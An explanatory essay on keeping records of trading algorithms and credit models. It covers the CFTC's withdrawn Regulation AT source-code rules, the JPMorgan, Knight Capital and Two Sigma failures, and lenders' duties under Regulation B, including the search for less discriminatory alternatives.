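RTS 6 requires European and British firms to record changes to their trading software, but it does not expressly require them to keep the old software. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed that firms do both. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat or yen, at an agreed price on a later date. By 2014 more than 95% of trading on American futures exchanges was electronic, but the CFTC's rules were still largely designed for human traders in a pit.

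The proposal, Regulation Automated Trading or Regulation AT, also covered order limits, testing and the registration of trading firms. But much of the opposition was to its provisions on source code, the instructions that programmers write. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 without adopting it.

### The repository proposed in 2015

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) would have required each firm to keep a "source code repository", a managed store of the code it used in live trading and of every change to that code. An audit trail would have shown who made each material change, when, and why. The CFTC left firms to decide how to organise the repository.

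Access was more contentious. The CFTC put the repository under its ordinary record-keeping rules. *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*, by the law firm Katten, explained that firms would therefore have to keep the code for five years and that CFTC and Justice Department staff could inspect it on request, without a subpoena. The CFTC can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge, but it needs a court to enforce one if the recipient refuses. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2015), the CFTC could previously obtain such information only in more limited circumstances, and firms often negotiated the conditions.

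The three commissioners voted unanimously to publish the proposal for comment. One of them, J. Christopher Giancarlo, was already worried about how the agency would inspect, collect and protect firms' code, according to a summary of the meeting by DSG (2015). *CFTC on Automated Trading Rules*, an account by the securities industry association SIFMA, reports that he also objected to the cost for smaller firms and to letting staff examine their code repositories at any time.

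### What the 2016 text would have preserved

The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public round table in June 2016 and then received 19 more letters. In November 2016 it published a revision, this time by two votes to one, with Giancarlo against. Section 1.84 of the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) would have required firms to keep three kinds of record for five years, in their original format:

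- all the source code they used for algorithmic trading
- any records they produced in the ordinary course of business that tracked material changes to the code, including who made each change and when
- any logs they produced in the ordinary course of business that showed, in time order, what the trading system did

The CFTC defined source code broadly, to include formulas, scripts, configuration files, logic built into computer chips, and "parameters input into" a trading system. RTS 6 leaves it unclear whether new parameters count as a software change, but under section 1.84 the invented firm that retrains its price model every week would probably have had to keep every version it used, or about 260 files over five years.

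But the list did not include training data or rejected versions, so the archive would have preserved the model without showing how the firm arrived at it.

The revision also weakened the requirement to record changes. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that every firm have an audit trail, but the 2016 version would have required firms to keep only the change records and logs they already produced. A firm that had never recorded who changed its code would not have had to start. RTS 6 is stricter on this point because it requires every firm to keep a record of changes.

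| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered, by the CFTC's estimate | About 420 | About 120, with average trading of at least 20,000 contracts a day |
| Source code | All code used in live trading | The same, expressly including parameters and configuration files |
| Record of changes | Who made each material change, when and why | Whatever the firm already produces |
| Logs of the system's actions | Not part of the source code provision | Whatever the firm already produces |
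| Access | CFTC and Justice Department staff, on request | CFTC staff, after the commissioners approve |
| Vendors' code | Same duty as for the firm's own code | The vendor may certify compliance, but the firm must still get the code produced |

The commissioners could have approved access to source code through a subpoena, usually in an investigation of a suspected breach, or through a "special call", a type of demand that the agency's market surveillance staff already used for other information. The firm would have had to answer a special call promptly and at its own expense. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, pointed out that requiring the commissioners' approval made source code harder to obtain than other required records, which staff could request without a vote.

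### Objections to handing over the code

Many firms objected that their code was a trade secret. A firm's code contains its trading strategy, so a competitor who saw it could copy the strategy or predict the firm's orders and trade against them. Every official who reads the code adds to that risk. Frontier AI developers make similar claims about how they train their models.

The CFTC accepted that the code was valuable, but replied that it handled trade secrets every day and that employees who disclosed them could face dismissal, fines or prison. It also thought some firms had misunderstood the proposal, because the agency had never intended to collect everyone's code in a central store.

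Penalties for employees do little to stop hackers, however. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, argued that the government could not be trusted to keep the code safe. The federal personnel office had lost 21.5 million records to hackers. A former employee of the OCC had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives that he later could not find. The CFTC's own servers had just crashed in a denial-of-service attack, although this is weaker evidence because such attacks block access to a system and don't in themselves steal data.

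Giancarlo wanted the rule to require staff to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC said in the explanatory text that staff could take such precautions, but it did not put them in the rule. This dispute looks easy to settle, since one more paragraph in section 1.84 would have made the precautions binding.

His main argument concerned due process, the principle that the government must follow fair procedures before it takes someone's property. It runs roughly as follows:

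1. Source code is private property.
2. Before the government takes property, the owner must have a chance to contest the demand.
3. A subpoena gives the owner that chance, because the owner can challenge its scope, timing and manner, or claim a legal privilege.
4. A special call gives the owner no such chance, even if the commissioners have voted for it.
5. The special call therefore denies the owner due process.

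The CFTC mainly disputed the second premise as it applied to regulated firms. Federal law already required registered firms to open their books and records to CFTC staff without a subpoena, and Massad argued that firms trading by machine should face the same scrutiny as people trading by hand. The CFTC had also long reviewed information about trading strategies and companies' production plans, which weakens the objection that source code, unlike a record of past trades, reveals what a firm will do in the future.

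Giancarlo had a stronger argument when he questioned the need for the special call. It required a vote of the commissioners, just like a subpoena, so it would not have been faster. The CFTC answered that surveillance staff might need to look at code after an unusual market event, when nobody was under formal investigation. That is a real difference, but a fairly small one to justify the whole proposal. The text also did not stop surveillance staff from passing the code to the enforcement division, which could then have easily obtained it without a subpoena. No court ruled on the argument, because the rule never took effect.

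He also feared that other regulators, including foreign ones, would copy the CFTC and demand the code behind phones, search engines and driverless cars. The American government had opposed Chinese attempts to see companies' source code. Massad rejected this slippery-slope argument and said the CFTC faced a hard task in catching up with its markets.

The objection about small firms had the most effect on the text. Some commenters estimated that the 2015 proposal would cover thousands of firms, and the CFTC responded with the threshold of 20,000 contracts a day. This largely protected small trading firms, but not small software vendors, which would have had to recertify their products after each material change. The CFTC estimated the yearly cost at $2,892 for each of about 50 vendors. Commenters had already said that its estimates for the original proposal were far too low.

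Several people at the round table said that code alone would not show why an algorithm had misbehaved, and some commenters thought that CFTC staff would not understand it. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that regulators without the code would have to reconstruct manipulative algorithms from market data, which it considered impossible. The CFTC added logs to the list of records because participants had said that logs could help identify what triggered an algorithm's behaviour.

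The doubters were right that reading code can reveal little, especially when a model has learned from data. The code for the invented firm's price model might show only that the program multiplies its inputs by a few thousand numbers. But an investigator can also run the program on the prices from the day in question and compare its orders with the logs. That requires the code, parameters, logs and market data from the same moment, which is a good reason to keep them together.

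### Keeping the code without giving it up

Section 1.84 would have required firms to keep their source code and to hand it over to the government without a subpoena. Most of the objections apply only to the second requirement. A firm that stores its old code on its own servers discloses nothing to the government, and it can still contest a subpoena. Thieves might target the stored code, but the firm already has to protect the code it is using.

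Judging by the comment record, opposition to keeping the code was much weaker. Two hedge fund groups supported a duty to keep it, though neither had an obvious reason to help the regulator. The Managed Funds Association (MFA) disliked the word "repository" but agreed that firms should have to retain source code and audit trails. According to the CFTC, the MFA recommended a general rule requiring firms to preserve their code, be able to produce current and earlier versions, and track material changes. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA) supported an obligation to keep internal repositories.

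The approach Giancarlo preferred in his dissent also depends on firms keeping their source code, although he called the repository requirement "notorious". He stressed that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena, but a subpoena is useless if the firm has deleted the version that matters.

Some commenters objected to the storage duty, mostly on practical grounds. The Futures Industry Association and others said that the ordinary record-keeping rules, which required duplicate copies and indexes, were poorly suited to source code. One commenter feared that Microsoft might have to disclose Excel's source code because a trader had built an algorithm in a spreadsheet. The 2016 revision exempted source code from the ordinary rules and excluded the code underlying programs such as Excel.

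The proposal was harder to apply to software bought from vendors. Most users of such software had never seen its code, and Giancarlo noted that vendors had already refused to give it out. Yet the trading firm would have remained liable if the vendor failed to produce the code. AIMA warned that vendors might stop serving such firms. A rule could instead have required vendors to store the code, or let them deposit each version with an independent custodian who would release it only under a subpoena.

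This evidence comes mainly from the CFTC's own summary of the letters, and the agency had an interest in showing some support. MFA wrote of preserving code "relevant to a given investigation", which could mean less than keeping everything for five years. A storage requirement would also have needed a list of the firms it covered, and many firms opposed registration. Still, a rule that required firms to store code and left regulators to obtain it by subpoena, which the CFTC never proposed, would probably have had a much better chance.

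### The withdrawal in 2020

Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017, after the change of president, and the proposal stalled. The CFTC received 27 letters on the 2016 revision. Commenters complained that it was too prescriptive, that its order controls could overlap and that it would cost more than it was worth.

In June 2020, under a later chairman, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejected the new registration requirement, the production of source code without a subpoena, and detailed rules on risk controls. The requirement to store code was withdrawn with the rest of the proposal. The notice did not list it among the rejected policies, although it also ruled out "detailed, prescriptive requirements" in general.

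Commissioner Brian Quintenz welcomed the end of what he called a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the comments were worth using in future. Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, argued that dislike of a few ideas was no reason to throw away the whole proposal. He seems to have been right about source code, since the CFTC could have dropped the special call and kept the archive.

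### What governs American trading algorithms now

For futures, the main replacement is a set of three principles that bind exchanges. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), a law firm, reports that the commissioners adopted them by four votes to one on 8 December 2020, with Behnam dissenting. Exchanges had to comply by July 2021. Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must:

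- have rules for traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading
- apply automatic risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade
- promptly tell the CFTC's staff about any significant disruption

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for these purposes. The CFTC argued that exchanges understand their own systems best and need room to adapt. Better Markets found the principles too vague to enforce. The CFTC replied that it had already brought cases under similar principles, including a 2019 case over risk management at a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyers and sellers. Behnam had observed that the draft principles were only three sentences long and that exchanges already seemed to be doing most of what they required.

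None of the three principles is about keeping source code. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) supported them as an "incremental step" and noted that they apply to traders only indirectly, through the exchanges. Exchanges require some traders to keep detailed records of their orders. If the invented firm traded futures in Chicago, an investigator could probably see every order it sent, but the firm might have deleted the model that chose those orders.

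Share trading has separate rules. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule for brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. They must have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must keep a written description of these controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not require firms to archive their trading algorithms.

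Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has required its member firms to register the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise this work from day to day. These people must pass a securities trader's exam. An investigator can use the registrations to find out who was qualified to change an algorithm, but not who changed it.

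The CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply to AI agents that trade on a user's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. If an agent runs on a language model that another company hosts and updates, storing the agent's code would preserve less than it did for the algorithms of 2015. The trading firm could keep its own instructions to the agent and a log of what the agent did, but only the model's developer could keep a copy of the model.

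## Three failures: JPMorgan, Knight Capital and Two Sigma

A firm can use records of its models and software to prevent a loss or to explain one afterwards. Prevention is harder, because somebody has to read the record in time and be able to act on it. Official investigations of three American firms contain enough detail to judge what better records would have done:

- JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk it measured with a faulty model.
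- Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost over $460 million the same year after 45 minutes of unintended trading, because of a botched software installation.
- Two Sigma, which manages hedge funds, discovered in 2023 that someone had been altering its trading models. Prosecutors have charged a former researcher.

Of the three failures, Two Sigma's comes closest to an unrecorded change in a trained model. JPMorgan's involved a spreadsheet, and Knight's involved software that was not trained on data.

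### JPMorgan: a new model that halved the reported risk

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By early 2012 the office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Bruno Iksil, the trader who built the position, became known as the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move the market.

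The bank limited the office's risk partly with a measure called value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at the 95% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only about five trading days in every hundred. It gives no indication of how bad those five days could be. In the simplest case, where daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the formula is:

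value-at-risk = 1.645 × V × σ

V is the value of the portfolio and σ is the standard deviation of its daily returns, which measures how much they vary. A $10 billion portfolio with a σ of 0.6% has a value-at-risk of about $99 million. If someone halves σ by mistake, the figure falls to about $49 million, although the portfolio's risk has not changed.

In January 2012, the office started using a new value-at-risk model that contained a mistake of this kind. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation found a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the model's result. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4.0% to 4.4%, dividing the change of 0.4 by the average, 4.2, gives a move of 9.5%. Dividing it by the sum, 8.4,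 gives 4.8%.

The bank originally reported a value-at-risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to Evans in *FRM Fun 10 (Mon)*, a post on a forum for risk management students. The formula error may not account for the whole difference, because the new model also used a different method.

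JPMorgan's reviewers knew that staff had to enter data into the model by hand. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office did not. A Senate subcommittee published a report on the losses in March 2013. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of that report by the investment website Insider Monkey, quotes its finding that the model had "flawed and untested components". The man who developed the model at the portfolio manager's request also operated it. The OCC, the bank's main regulator, later called the way JPMorgan had put the model into use "shocking".

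The office also had a reason to want a lower value-at-risk figure. In January 2012 its trades had pushed the bank over its value-at-risk limit, and the bank's investigators thought the reviewers might have hurried because of the breach.

The validation file therefore contained a fair account of the manual process but no binding condition, such as a date after which the office could not use the model unless it had automated the spreadsheets. The formula error was harder to deal with because the reviewers did not know about it. Better documents might not have revealed it, since the written method could have specified the average while the spreadsheet used the sum. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating one day's figure from the raw data, or by investigating why the new model's results were half the old model's.

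A correct figure may not have prevented the loss. Even $129 million was only about a fiftieth of what the bank lost, because value-at-risk describes an ordinary bad day and these losses built up over months. But the limit would still have constrained the traders, so they would have had to shrink the position or ask senior managers to raise the limit.

Another risk measure gave the bank a much better warning. In February 2012 it projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, almost exactly what they did lose. A key risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which summarises press coverage of the Senate report.

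Accounts of the office's motives differ. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor. Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators* quotes the subcommittee's harsher finding that the office had "manipulated models" and "dodged oversight". A dated record of why the office wanted a new model, and what alternatives it had tried, would help to establish its motives. Better records would probably have done more to explain the loss than to prevent it.

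The bank could still run its old model, which let it correct the published figure. Between January 2012 and 2013, it used at least four risk models for this portfolio, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, a Bloomberg article reposted by Better Markets. Without the old versions, it would be very hard to tell whether a change in the figure from one quarter to the next came from the trades or from the model.

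The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the subcommittee also criticised the bank's supervisor, the OCC, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code so its customers could take part. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm, describes what followed.

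The new code went into Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything turned the function on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

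The failure then unfolded as follows:

- **27 July 2012:** Staff began installing the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.
- **1 August, from about 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system started sending emails to staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, but staff did not generally read messages of this type when they arrived.
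- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. Orders that used the old switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.
- **The next 45 minutes:** The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the trading.

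A change record like the one the EU requires from trading firms would probably not have prevented this. As with Citigroup's faulty software change, the record would have described what staff intended, and readers would have assumed that all eight servers had the new code. An automatic comparison of hashes, or fingerprints, of the code on each server would have worked better, because it would have shown that one server differed from the other seven.

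The SEC put more weight on written procedures. It found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event entirely. Knight had no written procedures for installing code on this router, although other groups at the firm had them. The SEC's finding is the best evidence in the three cases that a written document could have prevented a loss, but the document would have worked only by making a second person check the servers.

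Knight could also have limited the damage without knowing its cause. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

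Knight's documents about its controls were poor too. The SEC's market access rule required a written description of the controls by July 2011. A year later, Knight was still adding trading desks to the description, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. In their reviews, they never considered whether the router might malfunction. A complete table of systems and their automatic limits might have made that gap obvious.

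The chief executive's yearly certificate did not expose these problems. He signed a statement that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, rather than certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

Records might have helped most once the trading had started. Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, apparently without realising that the previous version was more dangerous. An up-to-date list of the functions on each server could have shown them this. Similarly, a lender's working copy of an old model is a useful fallback only if somebody has tested it recently.

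Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the market access rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Two Sigma: changing a model after its approval

Two Sigma trades on the forecasts of many separate models. Reuters journalist Stempel reports that it required each new model to make predictions that complemented the existing ones and did not duplicate them. There is a good statistical reason for this. If the errors of two forecasts have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

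σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging the forecasts cuts the error by 29%. If ρ is 0.95, averaging cuts it by only about 1%. A firm that mistakes the same forecast for two independent ones will be too confident and may trade too much on it.

In January 2025 the SEC penalised Two Sigma over how it had managed a database that held the parameters of some of its models. Staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to the database, and the firm took four years to address the weakness, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

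The penalties came to $90 million, and the firm voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* reports that two of the firm's companies paid $45 million each without admitting or denying the charges. Two Sigma said it had reported the matter itself in 2023 and had since improved its policies and oversight.

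On 11 September 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC brought separate cases against Jian Wu, a former researcher at the firm. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu designed models that the firm approved and released, then secretly changed their parameters. Prosecutors also allege that he tested models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform. When the firm began to uncover the changes, he allegedly made more to hide what he had done.

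In the civil case, the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC also alleges that the altered models effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while Wu presented them as original. The firm then traded shares in different amounts from those its strategies called for, which cost some clients at least $165 million.

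West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the changes produced about $450 million in unintended gains for other investors, including funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. A firm that looked only at its total profit would have had little reason to suspect anything. Wu's pay for 2022 was about $23.5 million. Stempel reports that Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but, according to the SEC, had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for 2021 and 2022.

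Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. No arrest or trial appears to have been publicly reported since, so the allegations remain untested.

If these claims are true, the validation papers described one set of parameters while the firm traded with another. The invented car lender would have the same problem if its validators approved a model on Monday and a developer edited the parameters on Tuesday. Longer documents would not have helped and might have made the firm more confident in a model that no longer existed. Validators can reduce the separate problem of misleading tests by choosing the test data and running the tests themselves.

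Three technical measures would have been more useful. Two Sigma could have blocked researchers from changing the live parameters of their own models without a second person's approval. It could have automatically logged every change, with the user and the time, in a file that researchers could not edit. It could also have compared a hash of the live parameters with a hash of the approved ones every morning, and refused to trade on any model where the two differed.

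Blocking unauthorised changes would probably have prevented the loss. A log that nobody read would only have helped to explain it afterwards, although that is still valuable if the person responsible is trying to hide what he did. If Wu's description of common practice is accurate, a log might also have been full of other people's unapproved changes, and his would not have stood out unless the firm had first enforced its approval rule.

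Stempel reports that in 2023 employees noticed that the output of Wu's models was more closely correlated with that of other models than they had expected. This was at least a year after the alleged changes began. A regular check of those correlations might have caught the problem earlier, and would not have required a record of who had changed what.

### Prevention and explanation

The table compares the three cases. The Two Sigma column relies partly on the allegations against Wu.

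| | JPMorgan | Knight Capital | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A new risk model contained a formula error | Old code remained on one server | Someone altered parameters after approval |
| What was on record | The manual process, and another measure's projection of a $6.3 billion loss | 97 error emails, and an incomplete list of controls | Approval of versions that the firm was no longer using |
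| Earlier warning | A risk manager dismissed it | Staff did not act on it | The firm took four years to deal with it |
| What might have prevented the loss | Independent recalculation, and a deadline for fixing the spreadsheets | A second check of the servers, and automatic limits on orders | Restricted access, and a daily comparison with the approved parameters |
| What better documents alone would have done | Helped to explain why the office changed models | Helped staff to respond, and perhaps exposed the missing limits | Very little |

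Restricting access would have helped most at Two Sigma. It would not have helped Knight, whose technician was allowed to install the code but did it badly. At JPMorgan, it would have helped to bar the model's developer from also running it for the traders.

Automatic records have an advantage over written ones in all three cases because they capture what a system did even if its operators misunderstood it. A hash would have revealed Knight's missing code, and a log could have shown the changes to Two Sigma's parameters. At JPMorgan, an automatic data feed would have removed the copying by hand, but it could still have run the wrong formula, so somebody would still have had to check the calculation.

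All three firms also had a warning that someone could have acted on. Large firms receive many warnings, though, and most lead to nothing, so it would be too simple to conclude that these firms should have heeded every one. The warning in Knight's emails looks obvious now, but the SEC's findings do not show how many similar messages staff received on an ordinary morning. JPMorgan's risk manager may have had reasons to distrust the projection that turned out to be right.

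A firm is more likely to prevent a loss if it decides in advance what happens when nobody responds to a recorded problem. JPMorgan's reviewers could have approved the new model for 60 days, with the bank automatically returning to the old one if the office had not automated the spreadsheets by then. Knight could have set its router not to start while an error message remained unexplained. Two Sigma could have given a named manager a month to restrict access to the database. Each measure needs a record, which helps to prevent a loss by triggering an action.

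### Why these cases are a biased sample

These failures became public because they were large and led to official investigations. When a validator rejects a bad spreadsheet, or a second technician finds the missed server, there is rarely a report, so these three cases can't show how often good records prevent losses.

These three failures can't even show that ignoring warnings makes failure more likely. Suppose 90% of trading firms ignore some serious warnings, and failures happen at random. The chance that three failed firms all ignored a warning is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. To learn whether warnings matter, an investigator would also need to examine similar firms that did not fail.

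Small failures are easy to miss. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data for live price quotes. In its order, the SEC called this a missed opportunity to review the firm's controls. Knight had fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but had not considered whether other systems could also send bad orders. Outsiders might have heard much less about this loss if the larger one had not followed.

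The sources have biases. JPMorgan had an interest in presenting its losses as poor judgement rather than deception. The Senate subcommittee was more independent, conducted more than 50 interviews and reviewed 90,000 documents, but it was also arguing for reform. Knight and Two Sigma settled, so no court tested the SEC's findings. Investigators also tend to look for breaches of the rules they enforce, which may be one reason Knight's faulty description of its controls received so much attention.

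The sample also favours failures that cost the firm or its clients a lot of money. These are easier to discover than errors that harm people who can't see the model. If the car lender wrongly refuses a thousand good applicants, it loses some interest income but sees no defaults, because it never made the loans. The applicants can't tell that the model was wrong either, unless they can find out how it treated them.

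## Lending decisions: records for applicants, courts and the EU AI Act

A refused applicant usually learns how a lender's model assessed her only from the rejection letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles her to an explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed duties in Regulation B, a binding rule that covers both small and large lenders. The invented car lender must therefore follow it even if the federal guidance on bank models does not apply to it.

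### The reasons in the letter

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific, main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a minimum score doesn't count as a reason. A lender that relies on a scoring model must name factors that the model scored.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed and naming the factors on which she did worst compared with them. In the car lender's formula, the effect of each factor is b × (x − a), where b is the parameter, x is the applicant's figure and a is the average among people who only just passed. The nine effects add up to the difference between her s and their average s.

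Take the applicant whose s rose from −3.0 to −2.8 when the lender retrained its model, so that an approval became a refusal. Suppose people who only just passed had an average s of −2.95 in both quarters, and six of the nine factors made no difference in her case:

| Factor | Effect under first-quarter parameters | Effect under second-quarter parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | +0.05 | +0.20 |
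| Time in current job | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.05 (approved) | +0.15 (refused) |

She was refused mainly because of her existing debt. If staff ran the calculation with the old parameters by mistake, the letter would give her time in the job as the main reason. She might then wait a year to reapply, when she should have been paying off a credit card.

Decision trees have no single parameter for each factor, so a lender using them would need an approximate method to rank the reasons for a decision. Different methods can give different rankings, which is a good reason to record the method along with the model's version.

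### Keeping the decision but not the model

Regulation B requires a lender to keep the file on a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the decision. The file includes the application, the information the lender used to evaluate it, and the letter giving the reasons for the decision. If the lender learns that it is under investigation or facing a lawsuit, it must keep the file until the matter ends.

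Regulators wrote the rule with paper files in mind, and it does not mention the model's parameters, training data or validation report. A lawyer could still argue that the parameters are information the lender used to evaluate the application.

If the lender refused the applicant on 20 April 2026, it could destroy her file after 20 May 2028, although she could sue under the act until April 2031. By then the lender would have retrained its model another 20 times.

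Even a complete file would answer only some of her questions. It could show that her s was −2.8 and that the letter gave her debt as the main reason. An investigator would need the model's parameters to check whether debt was really the main factor, and data on thousands of other people to find out whether the model turned down more applicants from one ethnic group.

### Which alternatives the lender turned down

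Lawyers speak of disparate treatment when a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race. A claim of disparate impact needs no such motive. It concerns a neutral-looking rule or model that harms one group more than another, and it usually has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the model harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a real business need.
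3. The applicant shows that another model would have served that need with less harm.

The model in step 3 is called a less discriminatory alternative. An outsider will struggle to build one without the lender's data, even though the lender may already have built and discarded one.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases. They base this on "model multiplicity", the fact that many different models can predict about equally well while approving different people. They want the law to recognise a duty on firms to make reasonable efforts to search for fairer models, since plaintiffs are badly placed to do so and defendants have had little incentive. If they are right, the useful questions in a lawsuit are whether the lender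 looked for alternatives and which ones it rejected, and a court can answer those only from the model's development history.

It's hard to say when a rejected model counts as a fairer alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a strict definition that requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. Regulators can check this only on a limited sample of data, so some apparent improvements will be due to chance.

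For example, suppose the car lender tests its live model and one rejected version on 2,000 applicants from a minority group. The two models disagree about 150 people. The rejected version would approve 90 of them and the live model the other 60, a difference of 30 people, or 1.5% of the group. If neither model really favoured the group, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the difference would have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12. The rejected version would then lead by 30 or more by chance about 0.7% of the time.

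That looks convincing if the lender tried one alternative. If it tried 40 and somebody picked out the best, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is:

1 − 0.993⁴⁰ ≈ 25%

This assumes the 40 comparisons are independent, which they wouldn't quite be. A record of how many versions the lender tried protects it if one of them looked better only by chance, but also exposes it if it ignored a model that was better.

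Missing data adds to the uncertainty. The lender knows whether approved applicants repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. Regulation B generally forbids it to ask car-loan applicants their race, so analysts have to estimate race from names and addresses.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for less discriminatory alternatives, but present evidence that these limits are weak. A lender could hardly claim that the search was impossible, though it could reasonably dispute how long the search should have lasted.

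The main obstacle is the lender's own interest. A note that staff found a fairer model and rejected it is evidence against the firm, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to look for one, or not to write anything down. Regulation B shields some voluntary self-tests from disclosure, but only those that create information the lender couldn't get from its existing files, so a search through old loan data probably doesn't qualify. Voluntary records are therefore likely to lack the evidence a court would most need.

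### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), makes that advice more tempting. It appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), the bureau asserts that the act does not cover disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and makes it almost impossible for for-profit lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

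The CFPB's argument is partly about wording. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reads a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race as a ban on acting because of race, which does not cover an action's effects.

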